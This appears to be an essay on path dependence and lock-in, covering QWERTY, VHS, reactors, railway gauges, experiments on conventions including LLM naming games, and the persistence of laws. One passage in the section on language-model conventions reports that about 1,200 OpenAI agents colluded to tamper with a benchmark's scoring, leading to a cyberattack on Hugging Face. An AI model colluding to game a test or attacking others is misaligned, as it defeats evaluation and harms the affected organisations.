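Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed how QWERTY won. Popular histories credit a July 1888 contest in Cincinnati, in which Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, beat a rival who used a different keyboard and hunted for each key. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many such contests. McGurrin won one in New York a week after Cincinnati at 95.8 words a minute, but the next two competitors managed 95.2 and 93.8, so they could evidently touch type as well. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which did not have the QWERTY layout, and his companion reached 129 blindfolded.

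Liebowitz and Margolis inferred from this that QWERTY had beaten capable rivals on merit. They argued that a maker with a better keyboard could have trained people on it, since typewriter makers sold mostly to offices that had no typists yet and still ran placement services for typists in 1923. Puffert finds this plausible but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis offer no evidence that makers provided such training in the years when QWERTY took over. They also never answered David's claim that independent schools and manuals taught touch typing for QWERTY first. The Caligraph champions show that a gifted typist could memorise another layout, but not that an ordinary clerk could find a class that taught it.

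David replied to his critics without defending the navy study. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), he rejected their three degrees of path dependence as misleading for policy, and two years later he argued that the theory had never relied on the keyboard. A process can have several equally efficient possible outcomes, and it would still take history to explain which one came about. He thought it "just plain silly" to suppose that the importance of path dependence depends on whether QWERTY is the best keyboard available today.

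He also argued that any harm from a bad standard builds up over its whole life, including the effort people spend working around its defects. Comparing keyboards only on modern computers may therefore show almost no difference, because the manual typewriters on which a difference would have mattered are gone. In *QWERTY in the Long Run* (2009), the historian Richard Langlois used the same fact to argue nearly the opposite. He observed that nobody could have chosen Dvorak's layout before Dvorak invented it, and that typing speed stopped mattering much once people composed their own documents at a computer. In his view, QWERTY was technically inefficient only between those two dates. That period still includes roughly half a century of typing pools, in which even a 5% advantage would have added up. Over years of work, that advantage might or might not have saved more time than the hundred hours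 of retraining took.

David's reply also clarified that by a historical accident he meant a choice made for reasons unconnected with the consequences that interest us now. Sholes worried about jamming typebars, and that worry had no bearing on what would suit a touch typist on an electric machine. The choice need not have been random, irrational or even unpredictable, so David's claim is weaker than the claim that chance selected the outcome, and much easier to defend.

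### Kay's counts of typebar jams

The economist Neil Kay has shown that the QWERTY layout was not an accident, if "accident" means that the letters were placed at random. In his 2011 paper, he calculated that the odds of all seven letters needed for the word "typewriter" falling in the top row by chance were about one in 5,000. He then turned to the more useful question of whether the layout did its job.

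Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), starts from the early typewriter, whose typebars hung in a circle and jammed most easily with their neighbours. With 26 letters and only 42 or 44 typebars, some letters had to hang side by side. Kay found that an alphabetical keyboard would have separated the most frequent pairs of letters about as well as QWERTY did, which counts against the common story that Sholes listed those pairs and separated them. He proposes that Sholes instead made sure that letters hanging side by side rarely occur together in English. H and N, for example, are both very common letters, but few words contain "hn" or "nh".

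To test the idea, Kay searched the text of *A Tale of Two Cities* for pairs of letters whose typebars were neighbours on an 1896 Remington. With QWERTY he found 158, or one about every 860 words. On the same machine, the Dvorak layout would have produced 5,099, or one every 27 words, and an alphabetical layout 9,649, or one every 14. For Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, Galbraith and Kay report 146 pairs with the 1873 version of QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak.

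Kay counted pairs at risk of jamming rather than actual jams. He also kept Sholes's linkage between keys and typebars, and a designer free to change it might have made another layout work. But the differences are so large that some such principle almost certainly guided the design. QWERTY was a much better choice for the machine Sholes was building than Dvorak's layout would have been.

Kay then looked at the versions of QWERTY that typewriter makers sold abroad. The layouts differ in which letters hang next to each other at one spot in the circle. He counted how often four pairs of letters from that spot appeared in a novel in each language.

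| Language of the novel | Risky pairs with English QWERTY | Risky pairs with the local layout |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 52 (QWERTY) |
| Italian | 3,375 | 3 (QZERTY) |
| French | 46 | 2 (AZERTY) |
| German | 146 | 14 (QWERTZ) |
| Spanish | 1,330 | 1,330 (QWERTY) |

The Italian, French and German layouts each suit their language, and Kay takes this as evidence of careful engineering. But Spanish typists got the English layout, although the French one would have eliminated those 1,330 pairs. Kay suggests that the Spanish market looked too small to justify a special design, and that American exporters then brought QWERTY there. If so, an unsuitable layout spread because of who was selling typewriters, which is close to what David means by an accident.

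Galbraith and Kay supplemented these counts with about 600 letters and business papers from Sholes, Densmore and their associates. Speed was a constant concern in the letters, which refutes the old story that Sholes designed the keyboard to slow typists down. Parkinson (1972) was still repeating that story a century later in *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard*. But the correspondents hardly ever discussed the layout and never explained it. Galbraith and Kay infer that the inventors were keeping their design principle a trade secret. A patent filed in 1875 is consistent with this, because it shows the keyboard in a drawing but doesn't claim it, and a claim would have revealed the principle. However, the inventors might also have said little about the layout because they thought it was minor, and Galbraith and Kay themselves say that it was just one technical fix among many at the time.

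In 2011 Kay thought the evidence supported David and Arthur on path dependence. In 2013 he accepted their account of lock-in but denied that the winner was accidental or inferior. By 2025 he and Galbraith had gone further, arguing that QWERTY had lasted for reasons largely independent of its history. Anyone can now remap a computer keyboard in moments, but almost nobody does. Kay and Galbraith also find QWERTY good at making the hands alternate, which speeds up typing. Typists switch hands at every letter in four of the five most common three-letter sequences in English. But five sequences are a small basis for preferring QWERTY to Dvorak's layout, and a different measure that they cite gives Dvorak a slight advantage.

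The ease of remapping keys in software is also weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems, because typists would still need a hundred hours of retraining and would still have to use other people's keyboards. Galbraith and Kay say that the gain from any other layout is too small to justify a change. They may well be right, but a standard can be locked in even if it is good.

QWERTY's persistence is beyond dispute. The letters did not fall into place by luck, but David's milder version of that claim holds up fairly well. Sholes solved a problem with his own machine, and people with quite different machines inherited the solution. Touch-typing lessons probably gave QWERTY its victory in the 1890s, but this is unproven. Estimates of QWERTY's disadvantage have fallen from the 20–40% that Apple advertised to between zero and 10%, and they apply only to machines developed after Sholes's.

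### VHS and Betamax

Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS competed as formats for home video recorders from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Betamax came first but VHS won, and people often cite this as a victory for the worse product. The outcome counts against the popular version of lock-in theory, in which whoever starts first wins. It is consistent with Arthur's model, in which a lead can vanish as long as it stays below the critical size.

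In 1990, Arthur attributed VHS's victory over Betamax to video rental. Shops stocked more films for the format that more customers owned, and new customers bought the format with more films. He added tentatively that if Betamax had the better picture, as many people believed, the market had not made the best choice. According to Puffert, a closer history by Cusumano and colleagues supported only part of this account. Rental worked as Arthur described, and it explains why Sony finally withdrew Betamax instead of keeping it on sale as an alternative. But the rental business grew only after VHS was well ahead, so it cannot explain how VHS gained its lead.

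Cusumano and colleagues give three reasons for VHS's early lead. JVC shared its format with several large competitors, while Sony proceeded without major partners. The VHS group quickly built a lot of manufacturing capacity. JVC also chose a longer playing time, while Sony had chosen a smaller cassette that in the early years could not hold a whole American football game. As VHS pulled ahead, manufacturers and distributors backed it because they saw others backing it and expected a single winner.

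Liebowitz and Margolis answered that VHS won because it supplied the long tapes buyers wanted, and that path dependence played no part. They also collected substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better system for consumers. Puffert accepts that they refuted the claim that VHS was inferior. He disagrees about the role of history, because Sony soon made Betamax tapes long enough to record a football game, but by then the format's early losses were causing further losses. Liebowitz later denied that VHS's advantage was temporary. Its larger cassette held more tape, so for any given playing time the tape could run faster, which gives a better picture.

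If Liebowitz is right about the tape, VHS might have won from almost any starting point, and the case would hardly be path dependent. If he is wrong, the outcome depended on deliberate decisions by Sony and JVC, made with limited knowledge of what buyers would want. In either case, the winner was not chosen at random. VHS dominated home recording until discs replaced it, and the companies behind the DVD avoided another contest by agreeing on one format before they launched it.

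### Light-water reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use ordinary ("light") water both to cool the reactor and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, or graphite and gas. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light water won because the navy's design, developed to drive submarines, was ready when the United States first wanted civilian reactors. The government was in a hurry to show during the Cold War that nuclear technology had peaceful uses, and Cowan thought that this political aim outweighed the search for the most efficient reactor.

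Public money then helped light-water reactors build on their head start. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for most of the first full-scale American civilian plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, and the navy's reactor group oversaw its construction. Every light-water plant taught engineers something that made the next one easier to build. As Puffert summarises the argument, this learning kept light water the rational choice for later buyers even if another design had initially been more promising. A utility ordering a single power station had no reason to pay for the decades of experience that a rival design lacked.

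The account of why light water came first is persuasive and closely fits David's idea of an accident. Officials chose it for good reasons, but those reasons concerned submarines and diplomacy and had little to do with the cost of electricity over the following half-century.

Cowan was much more guarded about whether light water was inferior. He said there were scientific and engineering grounds for thinking that other designs might have proved superior after the same amount of development. No other design received that much, so there are no figures to check this against. Evidence from other countries doesn't settle the question either. Britain and France spent a great deal of public money on gas-cooled reactors, and Canada did the same for heavy water. France gave up its design for light water at the end of the 1960s, and Britain later built a light-water plant, while Canada kept to heavy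 water. A sceptic can say that two governments tried the alternative and found it inferior. Cowan's supporters can answer that by then those governments were comparing their own young industries with a design that had years of American experience behind it, as his theory predicts.

In his 1999 reply, David called light-water reactors "sub-optimal" without offering evidence, then warned a few lines later that such comparisons are never easy to make. His warning is sounder than his claim. When a technology wins early, people stop running the tests that would have shown whether it was better than its rivals, so inferiority may be hardest to prove in the cases where lock-in matters most. This difficulty doesn't justify assuming inferiority, but it does mean that the lack of proof counts for less with reactors than with keyboards, which researchers can test with typists.

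### Famous survivors and displaced standards

For forecasting, these histories are much better evidence that widely used standards persist than that they are inefficient. All three cases support a prediction that such a standard will still be in use in ten years, but they show at most a disputed disadvantage of a few percent. Even the evidence for persistence comes from a skewed sample. Economists chose to write about QWERTY because it had lasted for a century, whereas standards that dominated for fifteen years and then vanished rarely get an article. Forecasters therefore can't use the famous cases to estimate what share of dominant standards survive.

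David wrote in 1985 that his keyboard story was "simply illustrative" and did not establish how much of the world works this way. In 1999 he added that keyboards and railway gauges were useful for explaining the idea but not typical, because most such arrangements are disrupted more often. His critics choose their examples too. In *Typing Errors*, Liebowitz and Margolis list technologies that gave way to better ones, such as the operating system CP/M, which was replaced by DOS, and DOS, which was replaced by Windows. Such a list is no more representative than a list of technologies that lasted. To estimate how often dominant standards last, someone would have to list all those in a given year and follow each of them.

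Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, comes nearer to that, because Puffert has traced the gauges that lost as well as the one that won. George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the mine tramway where he had learned his trade, and more than half of the world's railways now use it, although many engineers would prefer a wider one. Plenty of established gauges did disappear. North America had six in widespread use by the 1870s and soon converted to one, and Britain's Great Western Railway abandoned its broader gauge in 1892 after more than fifty years. Yet wherever a region settled on a single gauge, it was one of the earliest, and early choices still affect the gauges used in every significant part of the world. Spain still has its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

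The best evidence that a bad standard can last also comes from railways. British coal travelled in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Van Vleck defended them as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from these. He estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society. The mines and other private owners held most of the wagons, and regulation required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay the owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the mines and the railways, and the small wagons soon disappeared. Puffert does not call this an avoidable error, because Scott did not estimate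 the cost of changing the rules sooner. Even so, the inefficiency was much larger than anyone has shown for a keyboard, and it depended on law as much as on technology.

The history of the typewriter itself includes a dominant standard that was replaced. Remington's machines struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the letters. This "up-strike" design prevailed in the late nineteenth century, and Remington sold more than 100,000 of its No. 2 model alone. In 1897 Underwood introduced a machine that struck the front of the paper, so typists could see what they were typing. Its No. 5 model of 1901 became the model for twentieth-century typewriters. Remington kept making up-strike machines until 1915, after the front-strike design had become standard.

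Underwood's typewriters displaced Remington's while keeping the QWERTY keyboard. Typists could switch without retraining, so the new design had only to be worth the price of a typewriter. The Dvorak keyboard required them to retrain for a smaller benefit. Windows displaced DOS in much the same way as Underwood displaced Remington, because users could keep their computers. Compatibility is not always necessary, and governments have replaced encryption standards that became unsafe with incompatible ones. But Underwood and Windows both offered a visible improvement and preserved what users had invested in most. Forecasters should therefore ask which part of a standard users have invested in most, because the rest may be fairly easy to replace.

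The change of machine also removed QWERTY's original purpose. Sholes had placed the letters to reduce jams on Remington's machines, but Underwood arranged its typebars differently, so the placement no longer helped. QWERTY persisted even though jams troubled typists for much of the twentieth century and, Kay finds, Dvorak's layout would have caused fewer of them on the new machines.

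## Experiments on conventions and switching

The typewriter market happened only once, but an experimenter can decide in advance which option is better, give the worse one a head start, and repeat the experiment with new people.

### Platforms with a head start

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, put players in markets of four, with two players of each of two types, like buyers and sellers. Players earned more when the other type joined their platform and less when the other player of their own type did. Only one platform was open for the first five of 15 periods, and in most markets it was the worse one. In each of the last ten periods, players chose between that platform and a second one.

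Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, later repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian business students and printed the payoffs. After the fee for joining a platform, a player in one version earned the following:

| A player's position | Original points | Points after Heggedal and Helland's change |
|---|---|---|
| With everyone on the better platform | 9 | 9 |
| With everyone on the worse platform | 7 | 7 |
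| Alone on either platform | 1 | 1 |
| On the worse platform with both players of the other type and no rival | 8 | 19 |

In Hossain and Morgan's experiment with 80 people, a player who was the only one to leave the worse platform fell from 7 points to 1. A group could in theory have stayed there for good, but none did. According to a summary by Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), the better platform had 90% of the market after four periods, even when it cost more to join. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of a QWERTY outcome "lies more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". The blog Marginal Revolution, in *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), proposed abandoning the theory, except perhaps for languages, where switching is truly difficult.

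That conclusion was too strong. With the original payoffs, Heggedal and Helland got nearly the same result, and the better platform kept more than 80% of the market once players had some practice. They then raised one payoff, in the last row of the table. A group could not settle in the position with that payoff, because the rival of the player receiving it would do better by following. The change also did not alter any player's best reply to the others. Yet the better platform's share fell below 30% in the last ten periods.

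*Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) had also found that markets tip to a plainly better platform, except when the worse platform was the safer bet for a player unsure what the others would do. In that case, the better platform got only 50–60% of the market. But Heggedal and Helland saw coordination break down even where the better platform was also the safer bet. Their data fit a simpler explanation, which is that players who had once earned the large payoff kept going back for it. They compare that payoff to a monopolist's profit, and the comparison suggests that a few firms that profit greatly from an old standard can keep everyone from settling on a better one.

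These groups were not locked in, though. From one period to the next, 27% of players changed platform, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Their failure was closer to permanent confusion than to lock-in of the kind QWERTY is used to illustrate. Heggedal and Helland did find that giving the worse platform a head start made players less likely to choose the better one, by 11 percentage points under the changed payoffs and 9 points under the original ones, though the second estimate is less certain.

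Escape was also unusually easy in this game. In Norway a point was worth 0.6 kroner, so a failed solo move cost a player 3.6 kroner, and the player could go back in the next period. Under the payoffs Heggedal and Helland report, if one player of each type had moved together, each would have earned 7 points, the same as by staying. In a group of four, half the market can move at once without any planning, whereas the 200 organisations in the earlier reporting-format example would need a committee to coordinate such a move.

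### Songs in eight parallel worlds

Players in the platform game could read in a table which option paid more. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied people who had to find out for themselves which options they liked. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands, where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, listened to songs and downloaded the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight "worlds", each starting from zero downloads, and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

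The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who could not see the counts. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than in the group without counts, and different songs became hits in different worlds. In a second experiment, the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, which made success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

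A false lead could have the same effect as a real one. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 people used a similar site on which the experimenters had inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity or unpopularity became real, but the market as a whole did not stay inverted.

Listeners gained nothing by choosing the same song as other people. The counts affected them only by hinting at which songs were worth hearing, and such hints matter more when quality is hard to judge. An organisation choosing among tests for dangerous AI abilities is probably more like the listeners than the platform players, because it can see which test others use more easily than it can see which test works. An early lead could then decide which of several decent tests wins, though it would be less likely to make a very bad one win.

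The music experiment is also relevant to how people interpret history. Within any one world, the more visitors knew about each other's choices, the more they seemed to agree, so the hits looked like the obvious winners. Someone who observed only that world could not have known that other songs had won in other worlds. Salganik and colleagues thought social influence would be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics, than in their experiment, where each person visited once and could not discuss the songs.

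### How large a minority must be

Neither experiment started from a settled convention that some people wanted to change. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired group members at random and showed both partners the same face. The partners earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money otherwise. Players saw only their own partner's answer and did not know how large their group was.

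Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and by the end only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other players adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and in one pair of groups a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

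Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. It fits a model in which people choose the name that would have earned them the most over their last dozen or so encounters. If they remember fewer encounters, a smaller minority is enough to change the convention. The estimate is also not very precise, because the experiment had only ten groups. In the model, a bias towards the established name only slightly increases the minority needed, but the researchers did not test this with people.

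The two names were equally good, and a player could switch by typing a different word, so the experiment isolates the difficulty of coordinating from every other obstacle to change. The result also applies to minorities with any aim, including those that want to weaken a useful norm. Centola and colleagues point to evidence that the Chinese government pays people to steer conversations on social media. A percentage threshold means less in a very small group. If five companies dominate an industry, each is already 20% of the group, and unlike the players, the companies are not interchangeable.

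### Norms that outlive their purpose

A norm may also gradually lose its purpose while people keep following it. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports laboratory experiments that created this situation. Participants' preferences moved slowly away from an established norm, and each participant had to weigh the benefit of deviating against the cost of being out of step with the others.

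*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* uses the results to test threshold models, which assume that a person's willingness to break a norm depends on how many others have already broken it. The model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the experimental societies. This is much more accurate than any forecast of song markets so far, but the experimenters knew the participants' payoffs, which a forecaster outside the laboratory would have to guess.

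When participants could set the penalty for nonconformity, they set it too high, so harmful norms persisted. The people who started a change tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conformity more. The groups created this lock-in themselves, without any equipment or sunk investment. This suggests that a safety norm backed by heavy disapproval may last well, but may also be hard to drop once it stops helping.

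The level of risk people face when a norm forms also affects how long the norm lasts. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, participants played a game for 30 days in which they could cooperate to avert a shared loss. Those who faced a higher risk developed stronger norms of cooperation, and these norms eroded less when the risk changed. The experiment was still short compared with the years it might take people to forget why they adopted a rule.

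### Leaders, followers and the cost of moving

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016) tested a version of Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model of switching in which players could not reverse a move and did not know one another's preferences. Once someone had moved, others followed much as the model predicts, but players were more reluctant to move first than it predicts. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* describes the same obstacle for norms, where people who move early are often worse off even if everybody has reasons to want the change. This reluctance is evidence against relying on many small users, deciding one after another, to reach a better standard unaided.

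Price can also decide the outcome. In *Adoption of a New Payment Method* (Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang, 2017), buyers and sellers traded with an established payment method while a new one competed with it. The group as a whole would do best if everyone used the new method, but participants could end up with either one, depending on the fixed fee for accepting the new method and on what both sides chose. The fee, a modest stand-in for the cost of retraining staff or replacing machines, was enough to keep the worse method in use in some markets.

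These results are compatible with Hossain and Morgan's. Hossain and Morgan's players knew which platform was better, were few enough to move at almost the same time, and could undo a mistake within minutes. Groups had more trouble when they lacked one of these advantages.

None of the games included a firm that owned a standard, so no owner could pay the early adopters of a better option, as Liebowitz and Margolis expect. Nor could anyone pass a law requiring the switch. Both omissions make escape look harder than it may be in practice, while the lack of old equipment and long-trained staff makes it look easier. The games also included nothing like an agency with a legal mandate. The experiments can therefore identify causes of lock-in, but they cannot show how often a real standard or law will last.

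### Conventions among language models

Researchers have run the naming experiment with AI models in place of people. This matters in its own right because groups of AI agents now work together outside experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files as they worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring. These efforts led to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

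In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) mostly used groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model. The agents met in random pairs and chose from ten letters, scoring 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's instructions included its last five encounters but did not mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, groups agreed on one letter within 15 rounds. The fourth, an older Llama model, took longer.

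Some letters became the convention much more often than chance would predict, even when a single agent with no memory had no measurable preference. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M, they picked M 51% of the time in their first encounter and 56% by their third. The agents responded slightly differently to the same pattern of successes and failures depending on the letter, and repeated encounters magnified the difference.

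This bias also affected how easy a convention was to overturn. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always chose the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, and groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any of them. The 25% threshold found in human groups is therefore a poor guide to populations of AI agents.

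In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the group. To simulate very large groups with little computation, they recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. In small groups, chance early on could determine which word the group adopted. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always adopted the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

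So chance mattered less as populations grew. In Arthur's model with evenly matched adopters, chance decides the winner regardless of how many there are. These agents instead had small leanings in their responses, which outweighed random early leads in large groups. History could still matter through the starting point, because Flint and colleagues found that in some cases either word was stable once everyone used it.

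In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed populations of 1,000 to 100,000 of these simulated agents on networks, where each agent could meet only its neighbours. The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. But the sparsest networks slowed agreement by a factor of up to 12, and the size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention depended heavily on its members' positions. On the most unequal network, the median size needed was 3% if the members held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were scattered at random and 35% if they held the least-connected ones.

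*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests of three models, including GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or rose slightly, while the models' own leaning towards one opinion tended to weaken.

It would be a mistake to use these findings about AI agents to predict human behaviour. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that language models behave inconsistently and with bias when they stand in for people in social simulations. The findings are limited even as evidence about AI agents, because choosing between two words is a simple task and the models that Passaro and colleagues simulated date from 2024 and early 2025.

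The most important finding for the persistence of conventions among agents is that the conventions depend heavily on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", populations based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four had nearly the same initial tendencies. A company that replaced the model behind its agents might therefore overturn a convention without meaning to. The naming-game studies used copies of one model in each population, so they don't show what happens while old and new models work side by side.

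## Statistics on how long laws and agencies last

Researchers can't run decades-long experiments on legislatures, but they can use government records to count the laws passed and the agencies closed. Much of this research tests an older belief that political arrangements rarely go away once made. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) defended that belief on theoretical grounds, arguing that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets, and often harder to escape.

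### Why political arrangements are hard to reverse

Pierson starts from the fact that most political action is collective. Joining a new party or lobbying for a law achieves little unless many other people do the same, so people back the side they expect others to back. Laws also bind those who dislike them. A citizen can't switch tax codes as easily as an employee with an annoying boss can look for another job, and people acquire skills and build organisations that suit the rules they live under. Officeholders can use their position to rewrite the rules in their own favour, which turns a small advantage into a large one. Politics also lacks a measure like price to show whether an arrangement is working, and people tend to keep their existing beliefs when the evidence is unclear.

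Firms in a market can escape a bad choice through competition, learning and investors who look far ahead. Pierson thinks all of these are weaker in politics. A badly run agency seldom has a rival that could take its customers. Politicians facing an election in two years bear the burden of a reform, while their successors enjoy the benefits. In 1981 President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem" in 2010. The people who design institutions also deliberately make them hard to change, because they expect their opponents to win power eventually. Some give up their own control over an agency so that their opponents can't control it later.

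Liebowitz and Margolis argued that an investor who sees a better option can profit by paying others to adopt it. Pierson replies that this does not carry over to political institutions, since nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital for a better regulator. The property rights and capital markets that lead investors to think long-term are also institutions, which somebody had to establish first.

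The article's evidence is weaker than its argument. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's list of the 58 American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for groups open to one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above that threshold about a century later. That persistence is impressive, but the list includes only associations that had already become huge. Pierson also concedes that governments can sometimes use their coercive power to make everyone switch at once, which no firm can do.

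### Change without repeal

A law can also change a great deal without being repealed. In their *Introduction* to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen complained that researchers understated how much was changing in rich countries, or treated every change as a small adjustment that kept the old system going. Their work led to a scheme of four forms of gradual change. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen 2012) ties each form to whether defenders of a rule can block its repeal and how much room officials have in interpreting or enforcing it.

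| Form | What happens | Example | When to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | Legislators add new rules beside the old one | Congress created tax-favoured private retirement accounts alongside Social Security | Defenders can block repeal, little room for interpretation |
| Drift | The rule stays the same while conditions change | Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour for over a decade after 2009 while prices rose | Defenders can block repeal, much room |
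| Conversion | Officials or courts turn the rule to a new purpose | Courts used the Sherman Act of 1890, a law against business monopolies, against trade unions | Defenders cannot block change, much room |
| Displacement | A new rule or body replaces the old one | Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining work to a new board | Defenders cannot block change, little room |

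A count of repealed laws would include only displacement. Drift and conversion leave a law's text unchanged, and layering keeps the old text while new rules take over more of its function. A law may therefore last a long time because its opponents found an easier way around it than repeal.

Béland and Powell object that these labels often describe an episode of change without explaining it, and that much of the research covers one policy area or one country at a time. The objection is fair. The two conditions offer a prediction, but it is easy to decide in hindsight that defenders could have blocked a repeal that never happened.

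### Policies that barely passed

Counting old laws also doesn't establish whether passing them had a lasting effect. Even if 80% of a state's laws from 1926 were still in force, they might have been popular ideas that the state would have adopted by now anyway. To measure the effect of passing a law, a researcher needs to know what would have happened if it had not passed.

To estimate this, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided in close referendums since 1900, with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. He then checked whether each policy, or a version of it, was in place in later decades.

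His method, a regression discontinuity design, compares measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed. A measure with 50.2% of the vote takes effect and one with 49.8% does not, yet the two are likely to be about equally popular, and rain on polling day might have decided either vote. Across hundreds of such votes, the narrow winners and narrow losers should be similar in subject, date and support, almost as if they had been assigned at random. He fits one trend to the outcomes of measures just below the threshold and another to those just above it, then measures the jump between the trends at the threshold. If the narrow winners are much more often in force decades later, passage is the likely cause. The comparison would fail if campaigners could steer a result to just over 50%, but that is hard to do in a statewide vote.

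Freitas-Groff estimates that narrowly winning a vote raises a policy's chance of being in effect 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in effect, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The gap narrowed mostly in the first years and decades, as supporters of failed measures tried again, and barely changed after that.

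The 80% figure is the relevant one for predicting whether a law will still exist, but the gap is more useful for deciding whether to campaign for it, because some of the surviving laws would have passed anyway. The gap is a conservative estimate of a campaign's effect, since it compares winning with losing a vote that was already going to take place. If nobody else would have put the measure on the ballot, Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign's effect is closer to 60 percentage points.

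He found a similar pattern across subjects, across left-wing and right-wing measures, and across measures with large and small effects on state budgets. The pattern did vary with salience, the amount of attention a policy attracts. Passage had a moderately less lasting effect on policies that directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the election cycle. He attributes the persistence to public interest peaking around the vote and then falling, so few people bother to repeal policies that passed or revive those that failed. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after living with a policy, or that policies built up their own support.

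That last finding does not fit easily with Pierson's account, in which people adapt to a law and so acquire reasons to defend it. Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people mostly forget about the law. Either process can make a law last, but they predict different results when somebody attacks it. A law that people depend on will have defenders, while a forgotten law may fall quickly once a determined opponent notices it. The evidence from state referendums supports Freitas-Groff's explanation over Pierson's.

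The design applies most directly to measures that nearly half the voters opposed. Freitas-Groff's simulations suggest that the effect after a century is about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55% support, because these tend to pass eventually even if they fail at first. He also has too few cases in any one field to tell whether the effect differs for, say, pollution rules. Results from his smaller samples of acts of Congress and of referendums abroad look broadly similar. But when bills failed in Congress, a weaker version often passed later, and taxes followed a similar pattern. The outcome of the first vote therefore seems to matter less for policies that legislators can adjust by degrees.

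An "operative" policy in Freitas-Groff's data is one that was in place, whether or not it was effective. Excluding policies that had arguably become obsolete made the estimated effect larger, because states had often repealed them. States therefore do repeal some laws that no longer do anything, but nobody has measured how many remain.

### How often American agencies die

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the first attempt to count how many agencies disappear, compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. According to *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010), only 15% of the 1923 agencies had gone. This seemed to confirm that agencies rarely disappear, but Kaufman admitted that his selection leaned heavily towards continuity, since many of his agencies carried out core functions of the state.

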